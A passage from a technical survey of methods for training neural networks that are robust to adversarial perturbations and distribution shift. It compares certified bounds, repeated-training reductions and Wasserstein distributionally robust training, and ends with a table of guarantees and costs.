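| Fashion-MNIST | 28 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 15.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7 | 32.9% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 43.5% |

The researchers chose the settings separately for certified and attacked accuracy, so the two figures can come from different networks. That is why the certified figure in the first row can be higher than the attacked one.

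At the larger radii, adversarially trained networks withstand attacks about as well as bound-trained ones, but we can certify far fewer of their answers. This is mostly because the bound is loose for networks that weren't trained on it, so the low certified figures don't show that these networks are fragile. The comparison also favours bound training because bound training uses the same bound for training and certification, and because adversarial training here used $\ell^\infty$ perturbations.

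Certified training can also reduce accuracy under attack. In the same study, Wong and Kolter's method gave 37.8% accuracy on MNIST for $\ell^\infty$ attacks of 0.3, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. At 0.1, the figures were 90.8% and 97.0%. The networks were all small, and none exceeded 55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the study provides little evidence about the best image classifiers.

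On the image data, Bertsimas and colleagues processed 4.8 batches per second with the guaranteed bound, 12.2 with Wong and Kolter's, 3.7 with multi-step adversarial training and 473 with ordinary training. Both certified methods were faster than adversarial training here, though checking all the corners takes a lot of memory.

The remaining minimisation over the weights is not convex with any of these bounds. A certificate is valid for whichever network the training produces, but a much better network with the same architecture may exist.

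### Robust solutions from repeated ordinary training

Another approach needs only an algorithm for ordinary training and calls it many times. Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor showed in 2015 that this works for convex robust problems. The number of calls grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, removed the convexity requirement for a finite list of losses $L_1,\dots,L_k$ with values between 0 and 1. Each loss might be the average error under one type of image corruption. Their method works as follows:

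1. Give all the losses equal weight.
2. Train a network to minimise the weighted average loss.
3. Increase the weights of the losses on which the networks so far have done badly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $T$ networks.

The method assumes a solver that always comes within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest weighted average. If $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any single network can achieve, the networks $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_T$ then satisfy

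$$\max_i\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(\phi_t)\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}}.$$

In the earlier game between a classifier and an adversary, network A has losses of 1 and 0.5 against the two attacks, and network B has losses of 0 and 1. When the attacks have equal weight, B has the lower average loss, so the solver returns it. The second attack then gains weight, and the solver switches to A once that attack has more than two thirds of the total. In the long run, the solver returns A about two thirds of the time, which matches the best random choice in that game.

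For losses that are convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy, averaging the predictions of all $T$ networks works at least as well as choosing one network at random, and does not require keeping a random choice secret. The average is a single, larger network. Finding a single good solution in the original class can be NP-hard, even with a perfect solver for weighted averages of the losses.

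The number of training runs grows slowly with the number of losses. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the formula requires about 1,100 runs for four losses and 11,000 for a million. But each run trains a whole network. In their MNIST experiments, Chen and colleagues used 50 runs for four corruptions, for which the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.24.

On four sets of corruptions, averaging the predictions of 50 networks reduced the worst-case cross-entropy from between 1.25 and 1.31 to between 0.19 and 0.34. The method also did better than training on an equal mixture of the corruptions. However, these tests used a short list of known corruptions, and an attacker would not be limited to such a list.

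The same argument applies to attacks on individual images if each training example keeps its own weights over $k$ possible perturbations. If each of 784 pixels can take two values, then $k = 2^{784}$ but $\ln k$ is only 543, so an error of 0.05 requires about 430,000 training runs. The method would also have to store and update $2^{784}$ weights per image, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues extend their result to infinitely many losses, but only if the loss is concave in the uncertain parameter, which is generally not true for networks.

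The assumption about the solver is also very strong. If some network is correct under all $k$ perturbations, $\tau$ can be zero, and a solver within any factor $\alpha$ of the optimum must find a perfect solution, so a single run on all the perturbed examples would be enough. The repeated runs matter only if no network is correct under all the perturbations or the solver makes small errors, and nobody has proved that gradient descent keeps such errors small for deep networks.

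Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave a similar reduction in 2020 that also covers new data. It converts any ordinary learner for a class into a robust one, and the number of calls to the ordinary learner depends on the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable. The ordinary learner must succeed on every distribution that the reduction gives it, and again no one has proved that neural networks do.

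One can collect harmfully perturbed inputs and require the network to classify them correctly. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) prove in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* that a finite set of such points is enough in principle, because classifying a point correctly with some margin guarantees that a small neighbourhood around it is also classified correctly. But if each point guarantees a box of radius 0.00001, covering a ball of radius 0.1 around one MNIST image takes $10^{3136}$ points. In practice, they use a small set and measure robustness by the success rate of attacks.

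### Robustness to changes in the distribution

Distributionally robust training minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Like the shared budget of the support vector machine, this limit on average movement does not protect every data point separately.

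Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi proposed in 2017 to replace the limit with a penalty on the squared distance:

$$\max_\delta\;\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\big].$$

If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the input moves, this problem is strongly concave for every $\gamma$ above $K/2$, and gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation quickly. The average penalised maximum plus $\gamma s$ is an upper bound on the expected loss under every distribution that can be reached by moving the inputs an average squared distance of at most $s$. This method does not cover ReLU networks, because their slope can jump.

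It also becomes very cautious if the loss has small ripples. Take

$$L(\delta)=\delta+0.01\cos(100\,\delta).$$

The ripple is only 0.01 high, but it forces $\gamma$ to be at least 50. With $\gamma=50$, the penalised maximum lies at $\delta\approx0.005$. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the resulting bound is 0.51, although the true maximum is about 0.09. A smaller penalty would allow a tighter bound, but the inner problem might then have several local maxima. The method is therefore most useful for small perturbations. The outer problem over the weights remains nonconvex.

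Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, make both problems tractable by returning to the convex form of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They fix a random sample of activation patterns and copy each input $x_j$ twice for every pattern that is active on it. With the absolute error as the loss, training becomes a linear regression on these longer inputs, subject to the constraints on the patterns. The robust version minimises

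$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n|\beta^\top\hat z_j|+\epsilon\|\beta\|_*,$$

where $\hat z_j$ contains the longer input and the label, and $\beta$ contains all the weights and a final −1 for the label. This is the familiar penalty from robust linear regression.

The convex problem is exact for changes to the longer inputs, but these do not correspond directly to changes in the original data. If 50 patterns are active, each input appears 100 times, so moving it by 0.1 moves the longer input by 1. Changing the input can also switch patterns on or off, which moves the longer input further, so I would not read $\epsilon$ as a radius around the original data points.

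Pallage and Lesage-Landry mainly want to protect predictions from corrupted training data. They tested the method on the hourly energy use of non-residential buildings in Montréal, where they could also require predicted energy use to be nonnegative on the training data. For trained networks, they propose a separate mixed-integer program to find the worst local instability.

### Guarantees and costs

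None of these methods guarantees a nearly optimal robust network with more than one hidden layer without assuming a solver that already trains such networks well.

| Method | Networks | Guarantee | Running time | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convex ReLU training (Bai and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Exact robust loss of the returned network on the training data; upper bound on the best possible value | Exponential in the data's dimension with all patterns; polynomial with a fixed sample of patterns | 600 images with 147 inputs, up to 72 neurons |
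| Quadratic neurons (Kuelbs and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Best robust network of this type for $\ell^2$ balls | Polynomial; one semidefinite constraint per example | Small tabular data sets |
| Interval propagation | Any depth | Certificate for each input that passes | A few times an ordinary pass | Used in current certified training |
| Convex outer bound (Wong and Kolter) | ReLU, any depth | Certificate for each input that passes | About 39 times ordinary training in one comparison | CIFAR-10, three hidden layers of 200 neurons |
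| Corner bound (Bertsimas and colleagues) | ReLU, any depth | Certificate for $\ell^1$ balls | $2d$ corners per example; about 99 times ordinary training on images | CIFAR-10, three hidden layers of 200 neurons |
| Repeated training (Chen and colleagues) | Any | Nearly optimal average over several networks, if the solver is good enough | About $2\ln k/(\text{error})^2$ training runs | MNIST, 1,024 neurons, four corruptions, 50 runs |
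| Distance penalty (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi) | Smooth, any depth | Upper bound on the expected loss after small average changes | Gradient ascent for each example at every step | MNIST |
| Wasserstein regression (Pallage and Lesage-Landry) | One hidden layer, ReLU | Best solution for the sampled patterns and the longer inputs | Polynomial for a fixed sample of patterns | Energy use of buildings |
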